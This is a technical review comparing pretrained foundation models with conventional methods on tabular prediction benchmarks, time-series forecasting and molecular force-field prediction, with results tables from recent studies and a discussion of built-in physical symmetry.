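TabArena tests models on rows drawn at random from the same table. That suits an auditor who wants to find fraud among last year's transactions, but not a bank that wants to stop fraud next month or a hospital group that plans to use its model at a new site. In June 2026, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues released BeyondArena with their paper *Beyond IID* to cover cases like the last two. They examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142. Most of the rest were duplicates, didn't represent a real application or had nothing to do with prediction. Of the 142, 103 use random splits, 21 use temporal splits and 18 use grouped splits, which keep all rows from a given hospital or country together in either the training data or the test data.

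The researchers compared three foundation models with eight conventional ones, including linear models, trees and neural networks. The foundation models did best on small tables and on random splits. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks did best on grouped splits and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. At least one foundation model was significantly better than all the conventional models on 50% of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The conventional models were clearly better on the remaining 30% (42 datasets).

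The foundation models also did worse on temporal splits, but this seems to be mostly because the temporal datasets are larger. Of these datasets, 57% have over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. In a statistical analysis that included all these properties together, only large size and grouped splits made a significant difference.

Qu and colleagues suggest this is because Kumo Tabular's artificial tables have at most 60,000 rows, and all the rows in a table come from the same process, so the model is never trained to predict for a new hospital. Larger tables also help the conventional models. McDermott and colleagues' argument about single-task models implies that a company with a million rows of its own has less need of data from other tables.

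The comparison may understate the performance of both kinds of model. The researchers tried only 25 settings per conventional model, so more tuning might improve the trees. They also didn't fine-tune the foundation models, and they removed the column identifying each row's group, which put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage.

Prior Labs released TabPFN-3.5 in September 2026, after adding grouped data and very wide tables to its generator. The model ranked first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned networks did better on the grouped, temporal and large parts. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best models on both grouped and temporal splits.

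The result on grouped data depends on a change in the test. For tasks in which rows of the same group can have different labels, Prior Labs gave its models the group column that BeyondArena normally removes. TabPFN-3.5 ranked first on grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows with the column and sixth without it. Prior Labs argues that the change is fair because tuned models already benefit from the group structure when testers choose their settings by how well they predict held-out groups. It also gave the column to other models at their default settings, and only Google's TabFM improved, though tuned versions of the others might too. A company can usually supply the group column, so the better result may be the more realistic one, as long as the company also gives the column to its current model.

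Kumo Tabular has since taken first place on BeyondArena, 50 points ahead of TabPFN-3.5, and its weaknesses are much the same. On grouped splits it ranks fourth, behind tuned versions of RealMLP, LightGBM and the neural network TabM. On tables with more than 100,000 training rows it ranks ninth, and seven of the eight models ahead of it are tuned networks or tree ensembles. On temporal splits it ranks third, three points behind TabPFN-3.5, which leads that part of the October ranking. Over the whole benchmark, its lead over tuned LightGBM corresponds to a win rate of about 83%, compared with 96% on TabArena.

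However, a model can still do well on tables that differ from the artificial ones it trained on. Kumo Tabular trained on tables with at most 100 columns, yet it ranks first on two scientific benchmarks whose tables typically have thousands. One contains Raman spectra, measurements of scattered light that chemists use to identify substances. All three sizes of Kumo Tabular beat RamanPFN, a foundation model built for such spectra, even though RamanPFN's developers had worked with an earlier version of the benchmark that contained 52 of the current 61 datasets.

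### Win rates and who runs the rankings

Prior Labs also publishes direct win rates for its best model, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking. On TabArena, it wins 96% of comparisons with the best model that isn't a foundation model, and on BeyondArena it wins 79% against RealMLP. The model does extra computation for each prediction, using a method that Prior Labs keeps secret, and is available only through the company's paid service and enterprise contracts. The downloadable version rates 44 Elo points lower on TabArena and 20 lower on BeyondArena. Its licence allows a company to test it on its own data but not to use it in production.

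The same people often build the models and run the benchmarks. Five of TabArena's seven authors contributed to TabPFN-3.5, and a sixth, David Holzmüller, is an author of Kumo Tabular and RealMLP. Four of BeyondArena's authors work with Prior Labs. Outright favouritism seems unlikely, though. The researchers declare these interests, make their code and data public, and reported in their June paper that their own models lost on grouped and large tables. NVIDIA's model also now ranks above theirs on both benchmarks.

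Overfitting to the benchmarks is a more realistic concern. If developers check each new design against the same public datasets, they will tend to keep whatever happens to work there. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they used parts of TabArena and BeyondArena during development, but they report that Kumo Tabular also ranks first on five benchmarks they hadn't used in this way. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to explain a lead of several hundred points over trees, but it could easily affect the order of the foundation models.

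### Language models and tables

A general language model can also read a table if someone writes each row as text, such as "age 42, monthly contract, three support calls". So far this works poorly for numbers, as Garnelo and Czarnecki's test of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. A likely reason is that a language model, unlike TabPFN, isn't trained specifically to predict missing targets from labelled rows.

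Language models do better as assistants to a tabular model. Kong and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash write code that created new columns for each dataset, test them by cross-validation and revise the code. TabFM, with its weights unchanged, made the predictions. This raised TabFM's TabArena rating by 172 points on classification and 337 on regression. Some of the gain may come from contamination, since the datasets are public and Gemini's training data could have included discussions of them.

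Pretrained transformers can also help with columns of free text, such as customer complaints. A small language model turns the text into a list of numbers, which the tabular model treats as extra columns. Kumo Tabular uses this method and ranks first on a benchmark of 80 tables that contain text or images, ahead of every model there that reads the raw text. Purucker and colleagues compared a large language model's numbers with an older method, simple weighted word counts. The language model usually did better on short entries, but the word counts nearly always did better on texts of more than 50 characters.

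## Forecasting: pretrained transformers against statistical formulas

Researchers built transformers for forecasting before anyone had pretrained one on a large collection of time series. Informer (2021), Autoformer (2021) and FEDformer (2022) were designed to predict hundreds of time steps ahead. Each model was trained from scratch on the data it had to forecast, so these models are a test of claim (a). Their developers reported large gains over ARIMA and other older methods.

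### One-layer models beat the early transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, suspected that the gains had little to do with attention. The older methods predicted one step, treated that prediction as data and predicted the next, so their errors built up over hundreds of steps. The newer transformers produced the whole forecast at once. To find out how much this alone was worth, Zeng and colleagues built about the simplest model that also does so:

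forecast = W × history

With 300 past values and 96 steps to predict, the model learns a 96 × 300 matrix of weights, W, and predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the past ones. One variant handles the trend separately. Another subtracts the latest value from the inputs before applying W, then adds it back to the predictions.

On nine datasets covering subjects such as electricity use, traffic, weather and flu, these models beat five transformers in nearly every test. Their squared error was usually 20 to 50% lower than that of FEDformer, the strongest of the five. On exchange rates, even repeating the last known value beat every transformer. Most of the transformers also did not improve when given a longer history, although they were chosen mainly for their ability to use long sequences.

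Zeng and colleagues attributed the early transformers' poor forecasts to attention itself. Attention ignores order, which matters more in a list of measurements than in a sentence, and position vectors restore only part of it. Later transformers forecast much better with the same basic mechanism, so a shortage of training data was probably at least as important a cause.

### Removing the language model changes little

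Developers next tried to reuse large language models, hoping that skill with sequences of words would carry over to sequences of numbers. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) took three such forecasters, built on GPT-2 and LLaMA, and made three reduced versions of each: one without the language model, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single small transformer block in its place. They then trained these versions.

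Thirteen datasets and two error measures gave 26 comparisons for each forecaster. At least one reduced version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts favour the reduced versions, because each forecaster had three of them and only one had to win. Many of the differences in error were also small, but the difference in training time was large. Time-LLM, which has 6.6 billion parameters, took 50 hours to train on the weather data, while its reduced versions took about two minutes.

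The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that removing the language model can be a misleading test if it also changes other parts of the system. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by keeping CALF's design but replacing GPT-2's learned weights with random ones before training. Of the four training set-ups they compared, this one gave the lowest error in 8 of 16 cases, and the original did so in 3. GPT-2's training on text was of little or no use for forecasting.

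Both corrections are out of date. They apply to transformers trained on one dataset and to language models repurposed for forecasting, while the models now competing with statistical formulas are of neither kind.

### What pretraining on many series changed

The current models learn from a huge collection of other people's time series, so they fall under claim (b). *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Sen and Zhou, 2024) presented Google's first TimesFM, which was trained on 100 billion time points. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes its successor from August 2026, which has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion points, some of them artificial. Users apply this model zero-shot.

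Like Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 uses patches as tokens. Each patch holds 32 values, so ten years of daily sales become about 115 tokens instead of 3,650, and attention has roughly a thousand times fewer pairs to score. The model adds blank tokens for the future and fills them all in a single pass. Earlier versions predicted one patch at a time, so errors accumulated. Some attention layers compare patches along one series, and others compare different series at the same moment, so a calendar of planned promotions can affect a sales forecast.

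For every future step, TimesFM-3 outputs nine quantiles, from the 10% level to the 90% level. If the 90% level for December is 140 units, a shop that stocks 140 should run out in about one such month in ten. Testers usually score quantiles with the pinball loss. At the 90% level, this loss adds 0.9 for each unit by which sales exceed the forecast and 0.1 for each unit by which they fall short, so the expected loss is lowest when the forecast is the level that sales exceed 10% of the time. A shop that wants to run out only one month in twenty needs the 95% level, which TimesFM-3 doesn't provide. Chronos-2 has 21 levels, from 1% to 99%, according to *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026).

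TiRex, one of the strongest pretrained forecasting models, is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. It reads a series in order and carries a running memory forward. The review *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists it at only 35 million parameters. *TiRex-2* (2026) reports that TiRex's successor and Chronos-2, a transformer, each win about half the tasks on the public benchmark fev-bench, although Chronos-2 has a slightly better average score. This suggests that pretraining on many series explains more of the progress since 2022 than the transformer architecture does.

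*TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) describes task-specific models as "being superseded by general-purpose zero-shot models". Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. But that ranking doesn't show whether any pretrained model beats a well-chosen statistical formula, and most public series have already appeared in some model's training data.

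### A test on 7,200 artificial series

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoided the training-data problem by generating new series from nine processes with known formulas. For six of them, a classical formula is right by construction, at least for the average forecast. These six include an ARIMA process with yearly seasons and an exponential smoothing process with trend and seasons. The other three, which fit neither family, are a sudden jump in level, growth that flattens out, and demand that is zero in most months.

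Each process produced 200 series at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 months), for a total of 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. Every method had to forecast the next 12 months. The researchers fixed the processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses before they ran any forecast, although they kept this protocol in their own archive and didn't register it elsewhere. These series can't have been in TimesFM-3's training data, but similar artificial ones may have been.

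Its rivals were:

- the seasonal naive rule, which repeats the value from 12 months earlier, or the latest value if there are no seasons
- Theta, a simple method that won an earlier forecasting competition
- automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which choose their own form for each series
- the average of Theta, ARIMA and exponential smoothing

The main measure was the mean absolute scaled error:

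MASE = average error of the forecast / average error of the naive rule on the history

A forecast that misses by 8 units a month, on a series where the naive rule missed by 10, has a MASE of 0.8. Ebrahim and colleagues divided each method's MASE by the lowest one in the same scenario, so the best method in each scenario scores 1.00.

| Method | Median scenario | Average | Worst scenario | Worst, without the two seasonal scenarios of 24 months |
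|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 1.14 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of three formulas | 1.11 | 1.27 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 1.37 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 1.61 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 1.47 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 of the 36 scenarios, ARIMA in 10, and other classical methods in the remaining 10. TimesFM-3 clearly beat every classical method except ARIMA, against which it was significantly better in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error in at least one scenario.

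ARIMA and exponential smoothing both did worst on seasonal series with only 24 months of history. Two observations of each calendar month were almost never enough for the automatic software to fit a seasonal pattern. A formula can fail on a series this short even if it exactly matches the process that generated the data. On data generated by an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive rule and 1.15 for TimesFM-3.

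With at least four years of data, the result reversed. ARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA process and 4 to 12% lower on the seasonal smoothing process. Even the seasonal naive rule beat TimesFM-3 at every length on the seasonal ARIMA data. The classical methods were given the 12-month seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 had to infer it. But when the researchers supplied the month as an extra input, TimesFM-3's error rose in seven of the eight seasonal scenarios.

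The figure of 1.31 needs some caution. Ebrahim and colleagues chose the worst ratio as a summary only after fixing the protocol. When they drew the processes' settings at random for each series, TimesFM-3's worst ratio rose to about 1.5, against at least 2.09 for every classical method. They also ran a version in which the classical methods had to test for seasonality instead of having it specified. ARIMA's worst ratio (1.58) was then level with TimesFM-3's (1.55), but ARIMA's forecasts in that scenario hadn't improved. The best error was higher because the seasonal naive rule was no longer given the 12-month cycle. A planner who has two years of monthly data and knows the sales are seasonal can therefore avoid most of the extra error by repeating last year's figures.

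### Best average and smallest worst case

The model with the lowest average error may not have the smallest worst-case error. Suppose a retailer compares two models on ten products. Model A is off by 10 units a month on nine of them and by 30 on the tenth, which averages 12. Model B is off by 13 on all ten. If every missed unit costs the same, the retailer should choose A. If missing by 30 would stop a production line, B is safer despite its higher average. If a planner can identify the tenth product in advance, the retailer can use B for that product and A for the rest, which lowers the average error to 10.3.

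For forecasts of up to 12 months, TimesFM-3 had both the best average ratio and the smallest worst-case ratio. Chronos-2 was within 4% of the best method in the median scenario, but its worst-case ratio was 2.75, so typical and worst-case performance need separate checks. TiRex's worst-case ratio was 2.24 and TimesFM-2.5's was 2.18, about the same as ARIMA's. TimesFM-3's small worst case therefore does not extend to pretrained models in general.

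TimesFM-3's advantage in the worst case also disappears at longer horizons. Ebrahim and colleagues generated the series again with 48 months to predict. For months 25 to 48, excluding the growth process, TimesFM-3 was 6% above the best method in the median scenario, against 9% for ARIMA. In its worst scenario it was 80% above the best method, against 41% for ARIMA.

On the longest series from the growth process, all three foundation models in this test forecast a decline that didn't happen. These series had flattened out near 200 before the forecast began and stayed there, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by month 48, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. TimesFM-3's error over the whole period was more than three times ARIMA's and more than seven times that of repeating the last value. Nobody has established the cause. A planner could catch this failure by comparing a long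 forecast with the recent level.

The retailer's third option, using different models for different products, has some support in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026). They exaggerated particular features of real series, such as the trend or the overlap of several seasonal cycles, and measured how accurately seven foundation models forecast the altered series. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate on at least five of eight features in every test set. But on real series with a given feature, the model that had done best on that feature was more accurate than the overall leader.

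### Demand that is usually zero

Spare parts and slow-selling goods often go months without a sale, so the choice of error measure can decide which model ranks best. Suppose a part sells five units in three months out of ten and none in the rest, in no predictable order. Forecasting zero every month gives an average error of 1.5 units, while forecasting the true average of 1.5 gives an average error of 2.1, because it is wrong every month. An absolute measure such as MASE therefore favours the forecast of zero, and a warehouse that relied on that forecast would never stock the part.

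Something close to this happened in the simulation. TimesFM-3's single forecast is its median, which is near zero when most months are zero. A forecast of zero for every month had a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at all four lengths, even though TimesFM-3's MASE was 22 to 27% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method. Measured by squared error, the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles did about as well as the average of past sales. The quantiles of past sales had a slightly lower pinball loss than TimesFM-3's quantiles.

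The other foundation models behaved similarly, so none of them had an advantage over simple summaries of past sales on this process. Demand in the simulation had no pattern over time, which suits such summaries best. A part that customers reorder every few months might have a pattern that a pretrained model could use.

### Real monthly series

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 monthly series from M4, a large forecasting competition held in 2018. The models forecast the competition's official 18-month test period, and the researchers compared the results with the ten best entries. The score is 1.0 for a simple benchmark, and lower is better.

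| Method | M4 score |
|---|---|
| The four best M4 entries | 0.831–0.849 |
| TiRex | 0.855 |
| Entries ranked fifth to seventh in M4 | 0.858–0.864 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of three formulas | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |

Without any tuning, TimesFM-3 matches good specialised methods from 2018, but not the best of them. Its lead over a plain average of three formulas' forecasts is less than 1%, and the test series may have been in its training data. The sample contains mostly long histories, and the foundation models do relatively better on short ones. With the last 24 months as input, TimesFM-3's error was 11% below ARIMA's and about 5% below that of the averaged forecasts. With 48 months, the averaged forecasts were about as accurate as TimesFM-3's.

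To rule out memorised answers, the researchers also forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest MASE (0.540) and TimesFM-3 had 0.607, but the difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3's average was made worse by a few series on which it extended a recent movement, such as the interest rate cuts of 2024, much too far.

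A company with thousands of products may care as much about running costs as about accuracy. TimesFM-3 is the larger model, but it needs less computing time than automatic ARIMA, which tries many versions of the model before choosing one. Automatic ARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core, while TimesFM-3 took 0.05 seconds on an ordinary processor running 12 threads. For 10,000 products, that is more than six hours for automatic ARIMA and about eight minutes for TimesFM-3. Automatic exponential smoothing needs about 18 minutes on one core.

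The licence may determine which model a company can use. Google's terms for the released TimesFM-3 weights exclude commercial use, so a company needs a separate agreement or a service such as BigQuery, Google's cloud database, where Google has said it will offer the model. TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 have no such restriction, but their worst-case results are poorer than TimesFM-3's.

### Energy forecasts and outside variables

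In all these tests, the models saw only the past of the series they had to predict. Many companies also have other information, such as next week's promotions or tomorrow's weather forecast. In *FETS Benchmark*, Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026) measured what such information adds on 54 energy datasets, with forecasts that mostly covered one to three days. They compared pretrained models with XGBoost and random forests, the usual choices in the energy industry. They trained and tuned the XGBoost and random forest models on each dataset's full training history, including weather and calendar data, while the pretrained models used at most 8,000 recent time steps. All the models used weather forecasts that would have been available at the time, not the weather that followed.

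The errors below are medians, as a fraction of the typical size of the series.

| Series | Chronos-2, own history only | Chronos-2 with outside variables | XGBoost with outside variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar output | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.508 |
| Power flows in the grid | 0.441 | 0.379 | 0.460 |
| Market prices | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.462 |
| Heat demand | 0.761 | 0.762 | 0.916 |
| Household electricity use | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.985 |
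| All 54 datasets | 0.573 | 0.472 | 0.611 |

Weather forecasts cut Chronos-2's error on wind and solar output by more than a third. Without them, it was less accurate than XGBoost. The forecasts made no difference for households, which follow their own habits. TiRex-2 did almost as well as Chronos-2 overall (0.474), which again suggests that the transformer isn't essential. For TimesFM-2.5, outside variables cut the error on wind and solar output from 0.566 to 0.412 but raised it on market prices from 0.334 to 0.432, and its overall median hardly changed. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model that accepts outside variables uses them well on every kind of series.

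Obermeier and colleagues found none of their datasets in the models' published training sources, and the pretrained models kept their lead on the datasets least likely to have leaked. The comparison may still somewhat understate how well the tree models can perform. XGBoost used its own predictions as inputs for later steps, as the older methods in Zeng and colleagues' study did, although a version that predicted many steps at once did no better. Obermeier and colleagues also tuned the tree models on no more than 5,000 time steps, less than two months of quarter-hourly data, and an expert might have built better inputs by hand.

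The model with the most wins again did not have the best average error. After fine-tuning on individual series, Chronos-2 had the lowest error in 18% of the tests, more than any other model, but its median error rose to 0.599. Chronos-2's developers recommend fine-tuning only for collections of roughly a hundred series or more, because otherwise the model may overfit.

The energy benchmark doesn't include ARIMA or methods that experts designed for one market. Pan and Ezzat (2026) included both in *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*. They forecast hourly electricity prices a day ahead throughout 2025, with electricity demand, solar output and fuel prices as outside variables.

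| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR, averaged | 3.92 |
| Chronos-2 with outside variables | 4.11 |
| CING-LEAR, designed for electricity prices | 4.20 |
| TabPFN-TS with outside variables | 4.52 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 4.64 |
| Chronos-2, past prices only | 4.70 |
| TimesFM-2.5, past prices only | 4.97 |
| TimesFM-2.5 with outside variables | 4.98 |
| TabPFN-TS, past prices only | 5.32 |

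Automatic ARIMA had a lower average error than every pretrained model that saw only past prices. Adding outside variables lowered the error of Chronos-2 by 13% and of TabPFN-TS, a version of TabPFN for time series, by 15%. With these variables, Chronos-2 narrowly beat the best market-specific method. Two other market-specific methods did worse than ARIMA. On data from a 2014 price-forecasting competition, the best pretrained model would have finished eighth, behind several specialised entries.

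The most accurate forecast came from averaging Chronos-2 with CING-LEAR, which lowered the error by a further 4%. Averaging works when two models make different mistakes. For example, if one forecast is 4 too high and the other is 2 too low, their average is 1 too high. A trading firm that already has a good specialised model may therefore gain more by adding a pretrained one than by switching to it, as long as the improvement is worth the cost of maintaining both.

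## Molecules: learning physical symmetry or building it in

Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, and the established networks for molecules have this fact built in. The fact is certain, whereas the assumptions in a sales forecasting formula are partly guesses, because nobody knows the true rule behind a shop's sales. Molecules are therefore a good test of whether a general model can do without built-in structure even when that structure is correct.

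### Energies, forces and rotation

The task is to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms from the atoms' elements and positions. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, then recalculates them for the new positions. Simulating 100 trillionths of a second can take 200,000 steps. The usual quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory, is accurate, but its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms. Researchers therefore train networks on its results, and a trained network computes similar values in a fraction of a second.

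Imagine a water molecule lying flat on a table, with one hydrogen atom pulled too far east of the oxygen. The force on that atom is an arrow pointing west. If someone gives the table a quarter turn clockwise, the arrow must point north, and the energy must stay the same. An equivariant network f guarantees this for every rotation g and every molecule x:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms by the same amount. A plain transformer doesn't have this symmetry built in, so it might predict a slightly different energy for the rotated molecule, or forces that point in slightly the wrong direction. The usual remedy is data augmentation, which here means training on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match.

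In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies this takes. They assume energies change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (Å), about a tenth of the length of a chemical bond. An atom 4 Å from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 Å², which holds some 20,000 patches of 0.1 by 0.1 Å. A large dataset can cover that many orientations, especially since similar groups of atoms recur in it at different angles.

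Other symmetries are much harder to learn this way. The order in which a file lists the atoms is also irrelevant, but 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in about 10³² orders. A molecule can also be moved to infinitely many positions in empty space. Almost all current models therefore build in these two symmetries, and the dispute is mainly about rotation.

A second dispute is whether to build in energy conservation. The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy, so a network can predict the energy alone, and the forces can be calculated from it. Predicting the forces directly is two to three times faster, but it doesn't guarantee that a simulated molecule's total energy stays constant.

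### A plain transformer on raw coordinates

*Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (Kreiman, Bai and colleagues, 2025) took the architecture of the language model LLaMA 2, left its attention mechanism unchanged and gave it raw atomic coordinates. The model was trained on 4 million structures from Open Molecules 2025, which includes biomolecules, electrolytes and metal complexes. Researchers in this field usually use graph networks, which link each atom to its neighbours within a fixed distance and pass information along those links. The transformer was given no such links, so it had to learn which atoms affect each other.

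After training, attention between atoms weakened with distance. In the early layers it fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do, and dropped off at around 6 to 12 Å, where designers of graph networks usually put the cutoff. In later layers it fell more slowly and extended further for isolated atoms than for crowded ones, which a fixed cutoff doesn't allow.

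A resemblance to electrostatics could be a coincidence, so the researchers also invented energies that follow a known rule. They kept real molecular shapes but defined the energy as a sum of 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴ over all pairs of atoms, where r is the distance between the two atoms. The learned attention fell more steeply with distance when the true rule was steeper. With little data, its rate of decay was far from the true power, but it came closer as the researchers added data and enlarged the model.

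Performance also improved with size, and a curve fitted to models of 5, 30 and 90 million parameters correctly predicted the error of a model with 306 million. Kreiman and colleagues then trained a transformer with a billion parameters and compared it with a small version of eSEN, a leading equivariant graph network trained on the same data with about the same compute. They tested both on molecules whose compositions were not in the training data.

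| | Transformer | eSEN, small version |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 117.99 | 129.77 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 18.35 | 13.01 |
| Time to process 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error was 41% higher. Most applications depend mainly on forces, so eSEN's advantage was more useful. The transformer was faster despite its size because its operations suit graphics chips much better than a graph network's scattered operations do.

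The transformer had also nearly learned rotational symmetry. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it to within about eight degrees on average. But they had trained the model on rotated copies, so they still supplied the symmetry, through the data instead of the architecture.

A medium-sized eSEN is more accurate than the small one, with a force error of 6.78 on the same test, as listed in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own model, TransIP, is a transformer that learns rotational symmetry during training. A small helper network predicts how the transformer's internal description of a molecule should change under a given rotation, and training adds a penalty for any mismatch. With 302 million parameters, TransIP reached a force error of 14.70 and processed about 25,000 atoms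 a second, against 15,000 for the small eSEN. But this version also received the distances between atoms as an input, and distances don't change under rotation, so the researchers had built in part of the symmetry.

Elhag and colleagues also found that relying on rotated copies alone to teach a transformer symmetry can fail. In short training runs, the transformer's force error rose from 180 to 485 as it grew from 14 to 302 million parameters, while TransIP's fell from 147 to 58. Kreiman and colleagues got much better results with rotated copies, but they trained for far longer.

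### How fast the error falls with more compute

A single comparison can't show which design will be ahead with ten or a hundred times the budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, therefore trained four kinds of graph network at many sizes on up to 34 million molecules from the same collection. For each kind, the lowest error at a given training compute C followed a power law:

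error = F × C^(−γ)

F is a constant, and the scaling exponent γ determines how fast the error falls as compute increases. Halving the error takes k times the compute, where k^(−γ) = 1/2, so k = 2^(1/γ). For the network with no rotational symmetry, γ is 0.142, so halving the error takes about 130 times the compute.

| Network | How it treats rotation | γ | Compute needed to halve the error | Error left after 100 times the compute |
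|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nothing built in | 0.142 | 130 times | 52% |
| EGNN | Carries arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times | 45% |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 15 times | 31% |
| eSEN | Carries finer directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 16% |

At the same price per operation, a laboratory that has spent $10,000 on training and wants to halve the error would need a run costing about $1.3 million with the unconstrained network, or $56,000 with eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same order among the four networks when they measured training time on identical chips, which matters because equivariant networks often use chips less efficiently.

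If these exponents hold at larger scales, they contradict the bitter lesson, because the advantage of the built-in structure grows with compute. Training the unconstrained network to respect rotational symmetry didn't bring it level with the network that has the symmetry built in. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry left γ unchanged and multiplied the computation by six, because it required five rotated copies of each molecule. When the researchers repeated 1% of the data a hundred times, using rotated copies prevented overfitting, but γ only returned to about 0.14.

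Symmetry may explain only part of the difference. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Going from no symmetry to the simplest equivariant design raises the exponent γ by only 0.031. eSEN's exponent also improved when the researchers let the network represent finer directional patterns, although the coarser version was already equivariant. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how much geometric detail a network can represent.

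### Why the two studies can both be right

Kreiman and colleagues' results seem to support learning the symmetry, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's seem to support building it in. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network was not a transformer. They left plain transformers out because training became unstable as they scaled them up. Kreiman and colleagues had the same instability when fine-tuning, and dealt with it by restarting failed runs at half the learning rate and using very large batches.

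The training also differed. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's largest models had to fit on one graphics chip, and in the main experiments they trained each model for one pass through the data. Kreiman and colleagues pretrained their transformer to predict the next token in a text-like description of each molecule, including its energy and forces, then fine-tuned it for up to 60 passes.

Finally, one study reports energy and force errors separately at a single budget, while the other reports how fast a combined error falls as the budget grows. A model whose error falls slowly can still be competitive at a particular budget.

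A rough calculation shows that the unconstrained graph network is a poor stand-in for the transformer. Kreiman and colleagues used about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. At that budget, the unconstrained network's error would be about 25 times eSEN's under Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's formulas, but the transformer's force error was only 1.4 times eSEN's. The formulas may not hold that far beyond small runs, and the two error measures differ, but the gap is large enough to make it unsafe to assume that the exponent of 0.142 applies to a transformer. It is still unknown whether a plain transformer falls further behind eSEN as budgets grow. Settling this would require training both models with the same care at several budgets.

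### Symmetric transformers

A fairer way to isolate the effect of symmetry is to compare two transformers, one with symmetry built in (equivariant) and one without. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulations of solid objects that fall and collide. The models had to predict the objects' positions at one moment from their positions at two others. Error fell with compute at a similar rate for both models, with exponents of 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, a difference within the margin of error. But the equivariant model had about half the error at every compute budget, over a thousandfold range. With an exponent of 0.268, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to match it.

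In this experiment, building in symmetry gave a constant advantage. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant code was less efficient. Brehmer and colleagues also found that with a small dataset, training on rotated copies of the data made the standard transformer as accurate as the equivariant one, provided it trained for thousands of passes. A laboratory with few quantum calculations but plenty of cheap computing time could therefore consider a standard transformer.

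The strongest recent results include transformers with the symmetry built in. *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph network that uses attention and is equivariant throughout. On a large test of inorganic materials, a version with 30 million parameters had the same force error as UMA-L, which has 700 million. This shows that a better design can make up for having far fewer parameters, but it doesn't test the value of building in symmetry, because UMA-L also belongs to a family of equivariant models.

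Another benchmark, Matbench Discovery, checks how well models identify stable crystals and predict how crystals conduct heat. Liao and colleagues compared models trained on the same dataset:

| Model | Rotational symmetry built in | Forces | Stable crystals (F1, higher is better) | Heat conduction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquiformerV3 | Yes | Calculated from energy | 0.863 | 0.275 |
| eSEN | Yes | Calculated from energy | 0.831 | 0.340 |
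| EquiformerV2 | Yes | Predicted directly | 0.815 | 1.676 |
| ORB v2 | No | Predicted directly | 0.765 | 1.726 |

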